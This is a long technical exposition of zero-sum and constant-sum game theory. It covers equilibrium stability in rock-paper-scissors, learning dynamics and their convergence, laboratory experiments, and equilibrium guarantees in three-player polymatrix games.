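The value is 0, and the only equilibrium strategy is to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The opponent earns s − p with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors, so the player's exploitability is the largest of these three differences.

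This is always at least the player's distance t from the even mix. The three deviations from 1/3 add up to zero, so the largest in absolute value balances the other two, and its size is t. If the player chooses an action too often by t, neither of the other actions is above 1/3, so the difference in which the overused action has a plus sign is at least t. If the player chooses an action too rarely by t, neither of the others is below 1/3, so the difference in which the underused action has a minus sign is at least t.

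The error bound can hold with equality. A player who moves a probability of 0.1 from paper to rock, starting from the equilibrium strategy, loses an average of 0.1 a round against either rock or paper, so the bound's modulus κ is 1. A player who instead moves the same probability from rock to paper loses an average of 0.2 a round against scissors.

An opponent can gain from a player's departure from equilibrium only by leaving equilibrium too. The best reply to a player who overuses rock and underuses scissors is to choose paper every time, which is at distance 2/3 from the even mix. The first player then has a reason to choose scissors, which gives the opponent a reason to choose rock. Whether play returns to equilibrium depends on whether these cycles shrink toward the even mix.

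### Evolutionary and neutral stability

Biologists studied this question for large populations whose members meet in random pairs. The shares of the population that choose each action form a mixed strategy x. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of mutants who play differently. If A is the payoff matrix of a symmetric game, x is evolutionarily stable when:

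- no strategy earns more than x against x, so yᵀAx ≤ xᵀAx for every y
- any other strategy y that earns exactly as much against x does worse against itself than x does against it, so yᵀAy < xᵀAy

The second condition matters because mutants are rare and everyone mostly meets x. If a mutant does as well as x in those meetings, only the rare meetings with mutants can make it do better or worse than x. A strategy is neutrally stable if it satisfies the first condition, and the second with ≤ in place of <.

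In a symmetric zero-sum game, every strategy earns 0 against itself, and an equilibrium strategy x earns at least 0 against every strategy. So x does at least as well against any mutant as the mutant does against itself, which makes x neutrally stable. Evolutionary stability also requires that if a mutant earns 0 against x, then x does strictly better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. But both earn 0, so x can be evolutionarily stable only if every other strategy loses to it. A mixed equilibrium strategy is therefore only neutrally stable, because each pure strategy in the mix earns 0 against it. If a few players who always play rock join a population in which everyone mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly, they earn the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove them.

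### Stable games and the borderline case

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, define a class of games in which following the crowd tends not to pay. (William Sandholm was an economist, and is not the Sandholm who worked with Anagnostides.) Suppose the population's shares shift from x to y, so that the payoffs of the actions change from Ax to Ay. The game is stable if

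(y − x)ᵀ(Ay − Ax) ≤ 0 for all x and y

The inequality means that the payoffs of the actions people switch to must not rise more, on balance, than the payoffs of the actions they abandon. If the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, the game is strictly stable. If the two sides are always equal, the game is null-stable. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the equilibria of a stable game form a convex set.

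Every symmetric zero-sum game is null-stable. With z = y − x, the left side is zᵀAz, which is zero because each term zᵢAᵢⱼzⱼ cancels zⱼAⱼᵢzᵢ. Zero-sum games between two separate populations, such as servers and receivers, are also null-stable.

A game between two separate populations can't be strictly stable. Each population's payoffs depend only on what the other does, so the left side is a sum of products of the two populations' shifts. Reversing one population's shift changes the sign of this sum, so if the sum is never positive, it must always be zero.

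If a win in rock-paper-scissors pays w and a loss pays −l, the left side equals −½(w − l) times the squared Euclidean distance between x and y, so the borderline case is w = l.

| Payoffs | Sum of payoffs when someone wins | Type of game | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win pays more than a loss costs | Positive | Strictly stable | Evolutionarily stable |
| Win pays what a loss costs | 0 | Null-stable | Neutrally stable |
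| Win pays less than a loss costs | Negative | Not stable | Neither |

A tie always pays 0, so only the middle version is constant-sum.

### Copying success leads to closed loops

In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of both natural selection and imitation, an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors the average payoff is 0, so the growth rates of r, p and s are

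r′/r = s − p, p′/p = r − s, s′/s = p − r

The three rates add up to zero, and their sum is the rate of change of ln r + ln p + ln s, so the product r × p × s never changes. The product has its maximum, 1/27, at the even mix, and each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that mix. A population that starts with half its members choosing rock and a quarter choosing each of the others has a product of 1/32 and goes round the same loop forever. Each action's share varies between 19.1% and 50%, and the distance from equilibrium never falls below 0.13.

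Play still averages exactly to the equilibrium over a whole loop. After one loop, ln r is back where it started, so s − p averages zero. The other two equations give the same result for r − s and p − r, so r, p and s have equal averages. Since they sum to 1, each averages 1/3.

Any symmetric zero-sum game in which an equilibrium strategy x\* uses every action has a conserved quantity of this kind, Σᵢ x\*ᵢ ln xᵢ. Its rate of change is the payoff of x\* against x minus the average payoff, and both are 0. With two populations, the conserved quantity also includes the corresponding sum for the other side, and its rate of change is again 0 because x\* and y\* each fix the payoff at v. Hofbauer and Sandholm use an equivalent quantity, the relative entropy of x\* with respect to x, as a measure of distance.

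If the size w of a win differs from the size l of a loss, the logarithm of the product changes at the rate (3/2)(w − l) times the squared Euclidean distance from the even mix. The population spirals in to equilibrium when w is greater than l, and outwards towards the edge when w is less than l. An arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can therefore determine whether a population of imitators returns to equilibrium.

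### Replying to the current population does better

Other ways of revising strategies do bring a null-stable game back. In the best response dynamics, members of the population reconsider at a constant rate and switch to the current best reply b, so the shares change at the rate b − x. In a symmetric zero-sum game the payoff of b, which is bᵀAx, equals the exploitability of x. Its rate of change while b remains the best reply is

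bᵀA(b − x) = 0 − bᵀAx

Exploitability therefore falls at a rate equal to its own size, so it decays exponentially. A population in which everyone starts by playing rock has an exploitability of 1, which falls to e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, after five units of time. Because κ = 1, the distance from equilibrium is then also at most 0.0067. The population still goes from rock to paper to scissors, but in ever smaller loops. Imitators circle the equilibrium because they move at right angles to the line that leads to it, whereas these players head straight for a corner of the triangle of strategies, which takes them inside that circle.

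Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that play converges to the equilibrium set in every stable game, including null-stable ones, under this rule and several others. They also show that convergence can fail even when the population moves towards better payoffs. In their example, players switch to actions that earn more than average, but are much less likely to switch to an action when the action it beats is also doing well. From many starting points in standard rock-paper-scissors, play then settles into a permanent cycle. Their theorems exclude such rules by requiring, roughly, that the weight players put on one action gives no information on average about the payoffs of the others.

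### What people do in the laboratory

The theory predicts that behaviour depends on the payoffs, and experimenters have tested this by varying them. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions in which groups of eight students played for 25 three-minute periods. Each student played against the group's average choice, and a coloured triangle on the screen showed which mixes were currently profitable. In some treatments students could change their mix at any moment, while in others they chose once every nine seconds.

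None of the games was constant-sum. In the stable game, a win gave 60, 60 or 30 points more than a tie, depending on the action, and a loss gave 12, 12 or 6 points less. In the unstable games, these numbers were swapped. Every game had a single equilibrium, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and an average payoff of 48.

With continuous choice, the groups cycled in the predicted direction, and in a mirror-image game they cycled the other way. The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as predicted. Theory also predicts that cycles die out in the stable game. The cycles there usually shrank over successive periods but levelled off at a Euclidean distance of around 0.1 from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps too large for the cycles to disappear.

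Averages over time were much closer to equilibrium. In the stable game with slow continuous adjustment, the average frequencies of the three strategies were 0.236, 0.265 and 0.500, and the average payoff was 48.03. The groups still differed from the equilibrium prediction by more than chance would explain. In the unstable games, the equilibrium predicted the averages less well than the time average of the cycle that best response dynamics approach.

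Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when students could choose only every nine seconds. Their measure counted how often the group's mix of choices crossed one line drawn outwards from the equilibrium, so it could have missed irregular or off-centre cycles.

Cason and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy that included the zero-sum game. In each of 30 sessions, eight people played 100 rounds, with a payoff of −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. Average play was close to one third each in all three versions. The typical distance from equilibrium was about what eight people choosing at random would produce when the payoff for a win was 1 or 3, and larger when it was 0.1. The four researchers reported no cycles, but random variation in a group of eight would hide a small cycle. If everyone chooses at random, the root-mean-square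 Euclidean distance between the group's shares and the even mix is 0.29 in any one round.

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found persistent cycles when people met in random pairs and chose in rounds. It explained them with a model of how individuals respond to the result of their last round, without fitting any parameters.

In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), people played a computer that used the equilibrium mix. They switched more often after a loss or a draw than after a win. After losing with rock they tended to choose scissors, and after drawing with rock they tended to choose paper. Both choices would have beaten the opponent's last choice, as would staying with rock after a win.

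If everyone in a population always did this, the players who chose rock in one round would choose paper in the next and then scissors, and the population's mix of choices would cycle without getting any closer to equilibrium. The habit did players no harm against the computer, but an opponent who noticed it could win nearly every round.

### Why two learners spiral outwards

Now let two players meet repeatedly, with each adjusting their own mix after every round. In gradient play, a player adds a small multiple η of each action's latest payoff to that action's probability. If the result isn't a valid mix, the player moves to the nearest one. The row player's update is

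xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + ηAyₜ)

where Π means "take the nearest mixed strategy". The column player does the same with their own payoffs, −Aᵀxₜ.

As long as no probability reaches zero, the sum of the two players' squared Euclidean distances from (x\*, y\*) changes by

2η(xₜᵀAy\* − x\*ᵀAyₜ) + η²(|Ayₜ|² + |Aᵀxₜ|²)

In rock-paper-scissors the first term is zero, because the even mix earns 0 against every strategy. Each step is therefore at right angles to the line from equilibrium, which increases the distance. Since |Ay|² is three times the squared distance of y from the even mix, and likewise for x, the total squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + 3η² each round. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles every 47 rounds until some probability reaches zero.

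Multiplicative weights is another common rule. Each player multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × its payoff), then divides by the new total. For very small η this is the replicator dynamics, which conserve the product of all six probabilities. With any fixed step size, the product falls. Each player's three payoffs add up to zero, so the exponential factors multiply to 1 and only dividing by the totals changes the product. Because the exponential function is convex, each player's total is at least e^(η × their average payoff). The two players' average payoffs sum to zero, so the two totals multiply to at least 1, and to more than 1 unless both players are at the even mix. Wei and colleagues note that both rules cycle and fail to converge even in games as simple as this one.

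### Why their averages converge

The players' average strategies can approach equilibrium all the same. Let a player's regret be how much more the best single action would have earned over all T rounds than the player actually earned. The two regrets are

- row player: maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ
- column player: Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − minⱼ Σₜ (xₜᵀA)ⱼ

When we add them, the payoffs actually earned cancel. If x̄ and ȳ are the average mixes, what remains is T times maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (x̄ᵀA)ⱼ, which is the duality gap of the averages. So

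duality gap of (x̄, ȳ) = (sum of the two regrets) / T

It remains to show that regret grows more slowly than T. Take gradient play and any fixed strategy x. Moving to the nearest valid mix can't increase the distance to x, so

|xₜ₊₁ − x|² ≤ |xₜ − x|² − 2η(x − xₜ)ᵀAyₜ + η²|Ayₜ|²

The middle term contains what x would have gained in round t. Summing over all rounds cancels all the distances except the first and last. In rock-paper-scissors |Ay|² is at most 2 and no squared distance exceeds 2, so the regret is at most 1/η + ηT. With η = 1/√T each regret is at most 2√T, and the gap of the averages is at most 4/√T. After 10,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.04. Since κ = 1, the average mixes are then within a summed distance of 0.04 of equilibrium. The same proof works in any finite constant-sum game, with different constants.

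But a player's average mix can be close to equilibrium even when their play is easy to exploit. Someone who plays long runs of rock, then paper, then scissors has an average close to the even mix but loses almost every round to an opponent who follows the pattern. In large games, averaging also takes extra memory and computation, because a program has to store and update a second copy of the strategy. So researchers also study the last iterate, the mix a player is using in the current round.

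### Optimistic gradient play

A small change to gradient play makes the last iterate converge. Each player keeps a reference mix x̂ alongside the mix x that they play, and assumes that the next payoffs will be the same as the last ones:

- play xₜ = Π(x̂ₜ + ηAyₜ₋₁)
- after seeing the round's real payoffs, set x̂ₜ₊₁ = Π(x̂ₜ + ηAyₜ)

The column player does the same. Away from the edges, each player adds twice the latest payoffs and subtracts the previous round's. In a game where payoffs rotate, this estimates the next payoffs and so turns the step slightly inwards.

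Wei and colleagues prove that play approaches X\* × Y\* at a geometric rate in every finite constant-sum game, even if it has many equilibria. Let L be the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can stretch a vector, and let η be at most 1/(8L). The argument has four steps:

1. Write dₜ for the Euclidean distance of the reference pair (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) from the nearest equilibrium, and mₜ for the sum of two squared movements in round t, from the reference pair to the pair played and from there to the next reference pair. Then dₜ² plus a small correction for the last forecast error falls by at least 15/16 of mₜ. Playing against an equilibrium strategy can't earn more than the value, so the linear terms never push play outwards, and the limit on η keeps the forecast errors small.
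2. The movement can be small only if neither player has much to gain. Suppose that moving from the new reference pair to some other pair would gain the players g in total per unit of distance. Then mₜ is at least (32/81)η²g².
3. By the condition that Wei and colleagues call saddle-point metric subregularity, which follows from the error bound, g is at least C times the distance from equilibrium for some choice of the other pair. Hence mₜ is at least (32/81)η²C²dₜ₊₁².
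4. The fall in each round is therefore at least a fixed share of what is left. The squared distance after t rounds is at most 64 times its starting value, divided by (1 + c)ᵗ, where c is the smaller of 16η²C²/81 and 1/2.

Step 3 depends on the shape of the game. Without it, play could slow down far from any equilibrium because the players had little reason to change their strategies. The changes also shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite and play converges to a single equilibrium.

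With the largest permitted η, the guaranteed rate depends only on C/L, and C is at least half the Euclidean κ. The table compares rock-paper-scissors with the game with stakes of 1 cent, 2 cents and 1 dollar. The last column comes from solving the update equations near the equilibrium, where all probabilities stay positive.

| Game | L | Euclidean κ | Rounds to halve the squared distance, as guaranteed | Rounds needed near equilibrium |
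|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.73 | 0.71 | 5,400 | 43 |
| Stakes of 1 cent, 2 cents and 1 dollar | 1 | 0.0053 | 31 million | 200,000 |

In rock-paper-scissors with this η, ordinary gradient play increases the squared distance by 1.6% a round, and optimistic play reduces it by 1.6%. The guarantee is very conservative in both games, but it ranks them correctly. Anagnostides and Sandholm make the same point in general, with a bound on the number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/κ.

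Wei and colleagues also prove that the optimistic form of multiplicative weights converges geometrically, but their proof requires the equilibrium to be unique. In their test on a random game with 32 actions per player, both rules converged geometrically and the gradient rule was faster.

A player who only wants low exploitability can reach it in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on κ. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) gives a method that, for any matrix, finds a pair of strategies with a duality gap of ε in about ε^(−2/3) rounds of observing payoffs, up to logarithmic factors. For a gap of one millionth, this is around 10,000 rounds times those factors. No deterministic method can do much better in general. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a short distance from equilibrium still depends on κ.

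### Taking turns

Gradient play also behaves better if the players take turns, so that the column player responds to the row player's new mix instead of the old one. Programs that solve poker games have long used this trick because it works well in practice. Away from the edges it stops the outward spiral. If the equilibrium uses every action, the quantity

|x − x\*|² + |y − y\*|² + η(xᵀAy − v)

stays exactly constant from round to round, so the players neither approach equilibrium nor drift away from it.

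*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) calls the quantity an energy. It proves that the energy never rises, even when play reaches an edge, if the equilibrium uses every action and η is at most the smallest equilibrium probability divided by L. In the paper's simulation of rock-paper-scissors, the players' mixes hit the edge of the triangle several times, losing energy at each collision, and then circled without touching it again.

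The current mix therefore doesn't converge, but the average mix does, and faster than under simultaneous play. Nan and colleagues prove that the average mix's duality gap after T rounds is at most (9 + 4ηL)/(ηT). For rock-paper-scissors with the largest permitted η, this bound is about 54/T, or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds, while the bound for simultaneous play is 0.04.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the energy can rise, and the proof covers only play that starts close enough to an equilibrium. Nan and colleagues also numerically computed the worst case over all games of any size, for up to 50 rounds. The results suggest that the 1/T rate holds from any starting point, but nobody has proved this.

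### Fictitious play and regret matching

In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite zero-sum game these frequencies approach the sets of equilibrium strategies. If a set contains more than one strategy, the frequencies may never converge to any one of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time, so the frequencies converge to that mix.

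Moon proves that the frequencies never converge to a point, however the players break ties, if four conditions hold. One player's equilibrium set must have the same dimension as the set of all that player's mixed strategies, and every strategy in it must use every action. The game must have no strictly dominated actions, and that player's frequencies must start outside the equilibrium set, as they do if the players start with no prior beliefs.

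Moon's game from the section on three-card poker shows why. The row player's equilibrium strategies in that game choose row 1 between 1/4 and 3/4 of the time. If the row player has chosen row 1 less than 1/4 of the time, the column player chooses column 1, where the row player gets a payoff only from row 1. The frequency of row 1 can rise only in rounds when row 1 is a best reply, and in the round that brings it back to 1/4 the column player is still choosing column 1. Row 1 is therefore the only best reply when the frequency enters the equilibrium set.

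Inside the set, the column player chooses column 3, which gives both rows the same payoff, so the row player has no reason to switch and keeps choosing row 1 until its frequency exceeds 3/4. Then the column player switches to column 2, and the process reverses. Each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as the players have already played, so the swings take longer each time but do not shrink.

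Regret matching, the basis of the program that solved limit hold'em, chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more the player would have earned so far by always choosing it, and ignores actions that would have earned less. The players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, but their current strategies may not, even in games with three actions per player.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies a recent version of regret matching that looks one step ahead, as optimistic play does, and divides the vector of accumulated regrets by its length. The length sets the step size, because the longer the vector gets, the less one round can change the mix.

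Li and Huang prove that the length grows to a finite limit, so the step size settles at a positive value. The current mixes then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, including games with many equilibria. Fictitious play can't do this in Moon's game. Nguyen and colleagues had proved the same result for versions in which the players take turns.

The rate is geometric under stronger assumptions: the equilibrium is unique, play is already close to it, and the limiting step size is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs among the actions the players use. Li and Huang ran the rule on 216 random games. In the 184 where they could resolve the limit numerically, the step size was always below the threshold, and the median ratio of the predicted rate to the measured rate was 1.000.

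Near equilibrium, the growth of the squared length in each round is also proportional to the square of the duality gap, so a program can track its progress without computing best replies every round. Li and Huang tested a similar signal on Kuhn poker. It tracked the gap closely and required 1/126 as many best-reply calculations as checking the gap in every round.

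## Three-player constant-sum games: what is lost and what subgame stability restores

When two copies of a no-regret learning program play a two-player constant-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach ones that guarantee the value against any opponent. Self-play is therefore a sound way to train a program for two-player poker. Programs trained in a similar way have also beaten professionals at six-player poker, but the constant-sum property doesn't explain their success.

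### A third player who absorbs the difference

Any two-player game becomes a three-player constant-sum game if we add a player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Suppose a third person, who makes no choices, pays the rewards of the two friends who want to meet at the station or the harbour. The three payoffs always add up to 0, but the friends still have three equilibria with different payoffs and can still miss each other.

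With three players, one player's loss is still a gain for the other two combined, but it may help only one of them. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) note in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that, as a result, finding an equilibrium is hard in three-player constant-sum games, because it is hard in general two-player games.

### Convex but not interchangeable

Interchangeability and convexity of the equilibrium set go together in every two-player game, whether or not it is constant-sum. Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1974), in *Structure of equilibria in N-person non-cooperative games*, prove that convexity implies interchangeability as follows. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, and that mixing them in any proportion λ also gives an equilibrium:

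(λx + (1 − λ)x′, λy + (1 − λ)y′)

The row player's mixture is a best reply to λy + (1 − λ)y′, so x and x′ are too. As λ approaches 0, λy + (1 − λ)y′ approaches y′, so x is also a best reply to y′. By the same argument for the column player, with λ approaching 1, y′ is a best reply to x, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium.

With a third player, the same steps show that x is a best reply to (y′, z′) and that y′ is a best reply to (x, z). But (x, y′, z′) is an equilibrium only if y′ is also a best reply to (x, z′), which these steps do not guarantee.

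A three-way version of matching pennies shows the difference. Three players a, b and c each show heads or tails, and each pair plays matching pennies for a stake of 1. In a match, a wins from b, b wins from c, and c wins from a. If the players show heads with probabilities p, q and r, and we write P = 2p − 1, Q = 2q − 1 and R = 2r − 1, the expected payoffs are

- a: P(Q − R)
- b: Q(R − P)
- c: R(P − Q)

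If b shows heads more often than c does, a's best reply is to always show heads. Then c shows heads less often than a, so b's best reply is to always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out the opposite case, so b and c show heads equally often, and by symmetry so does a. The equilibria are therefore exactly the triples in which all three players show heads with the same probability.

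These equilibria form a line segment from all tails to all heads, and everyone earns 0 in each. But if a plays tails, as at one end, while b and c play heads, as at the other, c loses 2 and could win 2 by switching to tails. Chin and colleagues used a game with the same incentives to show that, with three players, equilibria that form a convex set need not be interchangeable.

### Games made of pairwise games

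Three-way matching pennies is a polymatrix game, meaning that each player chooses one strategy, uses it in separate two-player games with some or all of the others, and receives the sum of their payoffs from those games. A polymatrix game is constant-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

The pairwise games don't have to be constant-sum. In an example from Cai and colleagues, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector watches one exit in their own district. Every exit belongs to exactly one inspector's district. An evader who gets through earns 1, and an inspector earns 1 for every evader caught, so the total payoff is always the number of evaders. But the total payoff in the game between one evader and one inspector is 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's district, and 0 otherwise.

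The payoffs stay the same if we give every evader 1 at the start and make those who are caught pay 1 to the inspector. Apart from the fixed starting amounts, every pairwise game is now zero-sum. Cai and colleagues prove that every constant-sum polymatrix game has a rewriting of this kind:

1. When player i changes action, the total payoff of i and j in their pairwise game may change. The other pairwise games must cancel the change, and those that i's switch affects don't involve j.
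2. The change therefore doesn't depend on what j is doing. So the pair's total is a part that depends only on i's action plus a part that depends only on j's.
3. Subtracting each player's part from that player's payoff makes the pairwise game constant-sum. Over all of a player's games, the subtracted parts add up to the same amount whatever the player does, because otherwise the total of the whole game would change.

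We can therefore assume from here on that every pairwise game is constant-sum. Each then has its own value and its own equilibrium sets.

### What survives

Linear programming still finds an equilibrium if the game is polymatrix. The variables are the players' mixed strategies and a number wᵢ for each player i. The program minimizes the sum of the wᵢ, with each wᵢ at least what any of i's actions would earn against the others' strategies. These constraints are linear because an action's payoff in a polymatrix game is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent's probabilities. In other three-player games, the payoff can include products of two opponents' probabilities.

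Suppose the payoffs add up to 0. A best reply earns at least as much as the player's current strategy, so the wᵢ can't add up to less than 0, and their sum is 0 only if nobody can gain by switching. Since Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, the minimum is 0 and the solutions are exactly the equilibria. Cai and colleagues also prove that the minimum is 0 using only linear programming duality, which makes the result a generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

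In a two-player constant-sum game, the equilibrium set is convex because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set. Chin and colleagues construct a three-player game with exactly two equilibria, in which every equilibrium uses every action of every player. A two-player game with that property has only one equilibrium. The conditions that make the first player indifferent reduce to 6r² − 5r + 1 = 0, where r is a probability of the third player, and the solutions are 1/2 and 1/3. The squared term comes from a product of two opponents' probabilities, which can't occur in a polymatrix game.

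The error bound also holds here. When the payoffs add up to 0, the smallest possible sum of the wᵢ for given mixes is the sum of the players' deviation gains. The sum of the gains, which is the several-player version of the duality gap, is the largest of finitely many linear functions and is zero on a convex set. The corner argument that proved the error bound for two players therefore works without change, and the sum of the gains is at least some positive κ times the distance from the equilibrium set. In general three-player games, low deviation gains do not guarantee that the mixes are close to an equilibrium, as the examples of Etessami and Yannakakis showed.

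**Self-play still leads to equilibrium.** In a general game, learners with vanishing regret approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of everyone's actions such that no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others keep following the distribution.

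The two friends can use such a distribution by tossing one coin and both going wherever it sends them. Each earns 1.5 on average by following the coin and would earn at most 1 by ignoring it. If each friend instead tosses a separate coin, with the same probabilities as before, they meet only half the time and each earns 0.75 on average. The row player could then earn 1 by always going to the station, so the separate strategies are not an equilibrium.

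In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the separated strategies are always an equilibrium. Each pairwise payoff depends on only one opponent's probabilities, so a fixed action earns the same against the joint distribution as against the separated strategies. Each player's average payoff under the distribution is therefore at least what any fixed action would earn against the separated strategies. These average payoffs add up to 0, so together with the separated strategies they solve the linear program.

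### What doesn't survive

Cai and colleagues use a chain of three players to show that a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Player a always shows heads. Player b plays matching pennies with both a and c. Player a wins against b if their pennies match, and b wins against c if theirs match. In the same notation as before, the payoffs are Q for a, Q(R − 1) for b and −QR for c.

In every equilibrium c always shows heads, and b shows heads with any probability from 0 to 1/2:

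| b's strategy | a's payoff | b's payoff | c's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads a quarter of the time | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player b earns 0 in every row and so is indifferent among them, but b's choice can shift up to 1 unit of payoff from a to c. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player who is indifferent between two replies can't change the other player's payoff by choosing between them.

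The equilibrium also gives c no guarantee. If b switched to heads, c would lose 1. Only mixing heads and tails evenly guarantees c a payoff of 0, and c does not do this in any equilibrium. If it did, b would always show tails to win from a, and c would then do better by always showing heads.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Almost all two-player constant-sum games have a unique equilibrium, so separate training runs usually lead to the same strategies. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) shows that polymatrix games are different. A player with m actions has m − 1 free probabilities. A zero-sum polymatrix game can have a unique equilibrium in which every player uses every action only if the total number of free probabilities across all players is even and no player has more than half of them.

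An odd total is impossible. The conditions that make every player indifferent are linear equations, and their coefficient matrix M satisfies Mᵀ = −M because the pairwise games are zero-sum. If M has k rows, its determinant equals (−1)ᵏ times itself, so it is zero when k is odd. The equations then have either no solution or infinitely many.

Three players with two actions each have three free probabilities in total. In three-way matching pennies, the indifference equations have infinitely many solutions. This remains true if the three stakes are unequal, although the segment of equilibria changes direction. If every payoff is random, the equations almost never have a solution, so at least one player uses a pure strategy in equilibrium, and the equilibrium can be unique. Bailey proves the full theorem for strategies that can be any real numbers, and notes that it carries over to probabilities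 only for equilibria that use every action.

Bailey also shows that if the players continuously adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoffs, their distance from every equilibrium stays constant, and their average strategies converge to the equilibrium nearest to the starting point. In three-way matching pennies, the players circle around the segment of equilibria. If they start by showing heads 70%, 50% and 60% of the time, they average 60% each. If they start at 30%, 50% and 40%, they average 40% each.

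Suppose a comes from the first run while b and c come from the second. Player c loses 0.08 a round and could gain 0.48 by always showing heads. Each player learned an equilibrium strategy, but a's strategy belongs to a different equilibrium from the one b and c learned.

### Offense-Defense

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, ask when a strategy learned in self-play still performs well against players who didn't train with it. For a given combination of strategies, they define a player's vulnerability as the player's payoff minus the lowest payoff the others could cause by changing their strategies while the player keeps the same one. In a two-player constant-sum game, this equals the most the opponent could gain by changing strategy, so it is zero at every equilibrium.

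Their example of an equilibrium with high vulnerability is a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. An attack on player 0 takes an amount β from player 0 if player 0 relaxes, and nothing otherwise:

| Player 0's payoff against player 1 | Player 1 attacks player 0 | Player 1 attacks player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 relaxes | −β | 0 |
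| Player 0 defends | 0 | 0 |

The game between players 0 and 2 is the same. Between players 1 and 2, someone who attacks the other while the other is busy attacking player 0 wins β:

| Player 1's payoff against player 2 | Player 2 attacks player 0 | Player 2 attacks player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks player 0 | 0 | −β |
| Player 1 attacks player 2 | β | 0 |

Suppose that player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone earns 0, and player 0 would still earn 0 by defending. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 wins β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so the switch gains nothing. The same is true of player 2, so this is an equilibrium. But in the pairwise game between players 0 and 1 alone, player 1 could gain β by attacking. Only player 2's attack makes this unprofitable in the full game, and likewise with players 1 and 2 exchanged.

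| | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches to attacking player 0 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both switch to attacking player 0 | −2β | β | β |

If both attackers switch, player 0 loses 2β. If only player 1 switches, player 0 loses β and player 1 loses nothing. New opponents might easily play this way without making a mistake by their own standards.

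This game has none of the problems of the previous examples. Its equilibria are the profiles in which players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes with any probability ρ from 0 to 1. All of them pay everyone 0, and any mixture or recombination of them is also an equilibrium. But player 0's vulnerability is 2ρβ, so player 0 can guarantee the equilibrium payoff only by always defending. With three players, an equilibrium strategy can therefore be unsafe even if equilibrium payoffs are unique and equilibria are interchangeable.

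### Subgame stability

MacQueen and Wright call the pairwise games subgames. They call a combination of strategies γ-subgame stable if the two players' strategies form a γ-equilibrium in every pairwise game. A polymatrix game is (ε, γ)-subgame stable if every ε-equilibrium of the whole game is γ-subgame stable. Offense-Defense is (0, β)-subgame stable, and no γ smaller than β works because of the equilibrium in which player 0 always relaxes.

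If a constant-sum polymatrix game is (0, γ)-subgame stable, a player who takes part in k pairwise games and learned by no-regret self-play has a vulnerability of at most kγ. The proof has four steps:

1. The strategies separated from a coarse correlated equilibrium are an equilibrium of the whole game, by the result of Cai and colleagues.
2. By subgame stability, each pair of strategies is a γ-equilibrium of its pairwise game.
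3. The player's payoff is a sum with one term for each opponent. Each opponent can make their own term as small as possible without coordinating with the others, so the worst total is the sum of the worst terms.
4. Each pairwise game is constant-sum, so the player's loss in it equals the opponent's gain, which is at most γ. Adding up the k games gives kγ.

The third step relies on the polymatrix structure. In other games, opponents who each look harmless can do damage together, as when two poker players must both fold for a third to win.

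The proof also shows that a player's vulnerability equals the sum of the opponents' deviation gains in their pairwise games with that player, so the bound kγ is exact if every opponent could gain γ. This holds for player 0 in Offense-Defense, where k = 2 and γ = β, and for c in the chain, where k = 1 and γ = 2. In three-way matching pennies, γ is also 2. When everyone shows heads, b could gain 2 from a by switching to tails, but c already wins against a and has nothing to gain. Player a's vulnerability is therefore 2, half the bound of 4.

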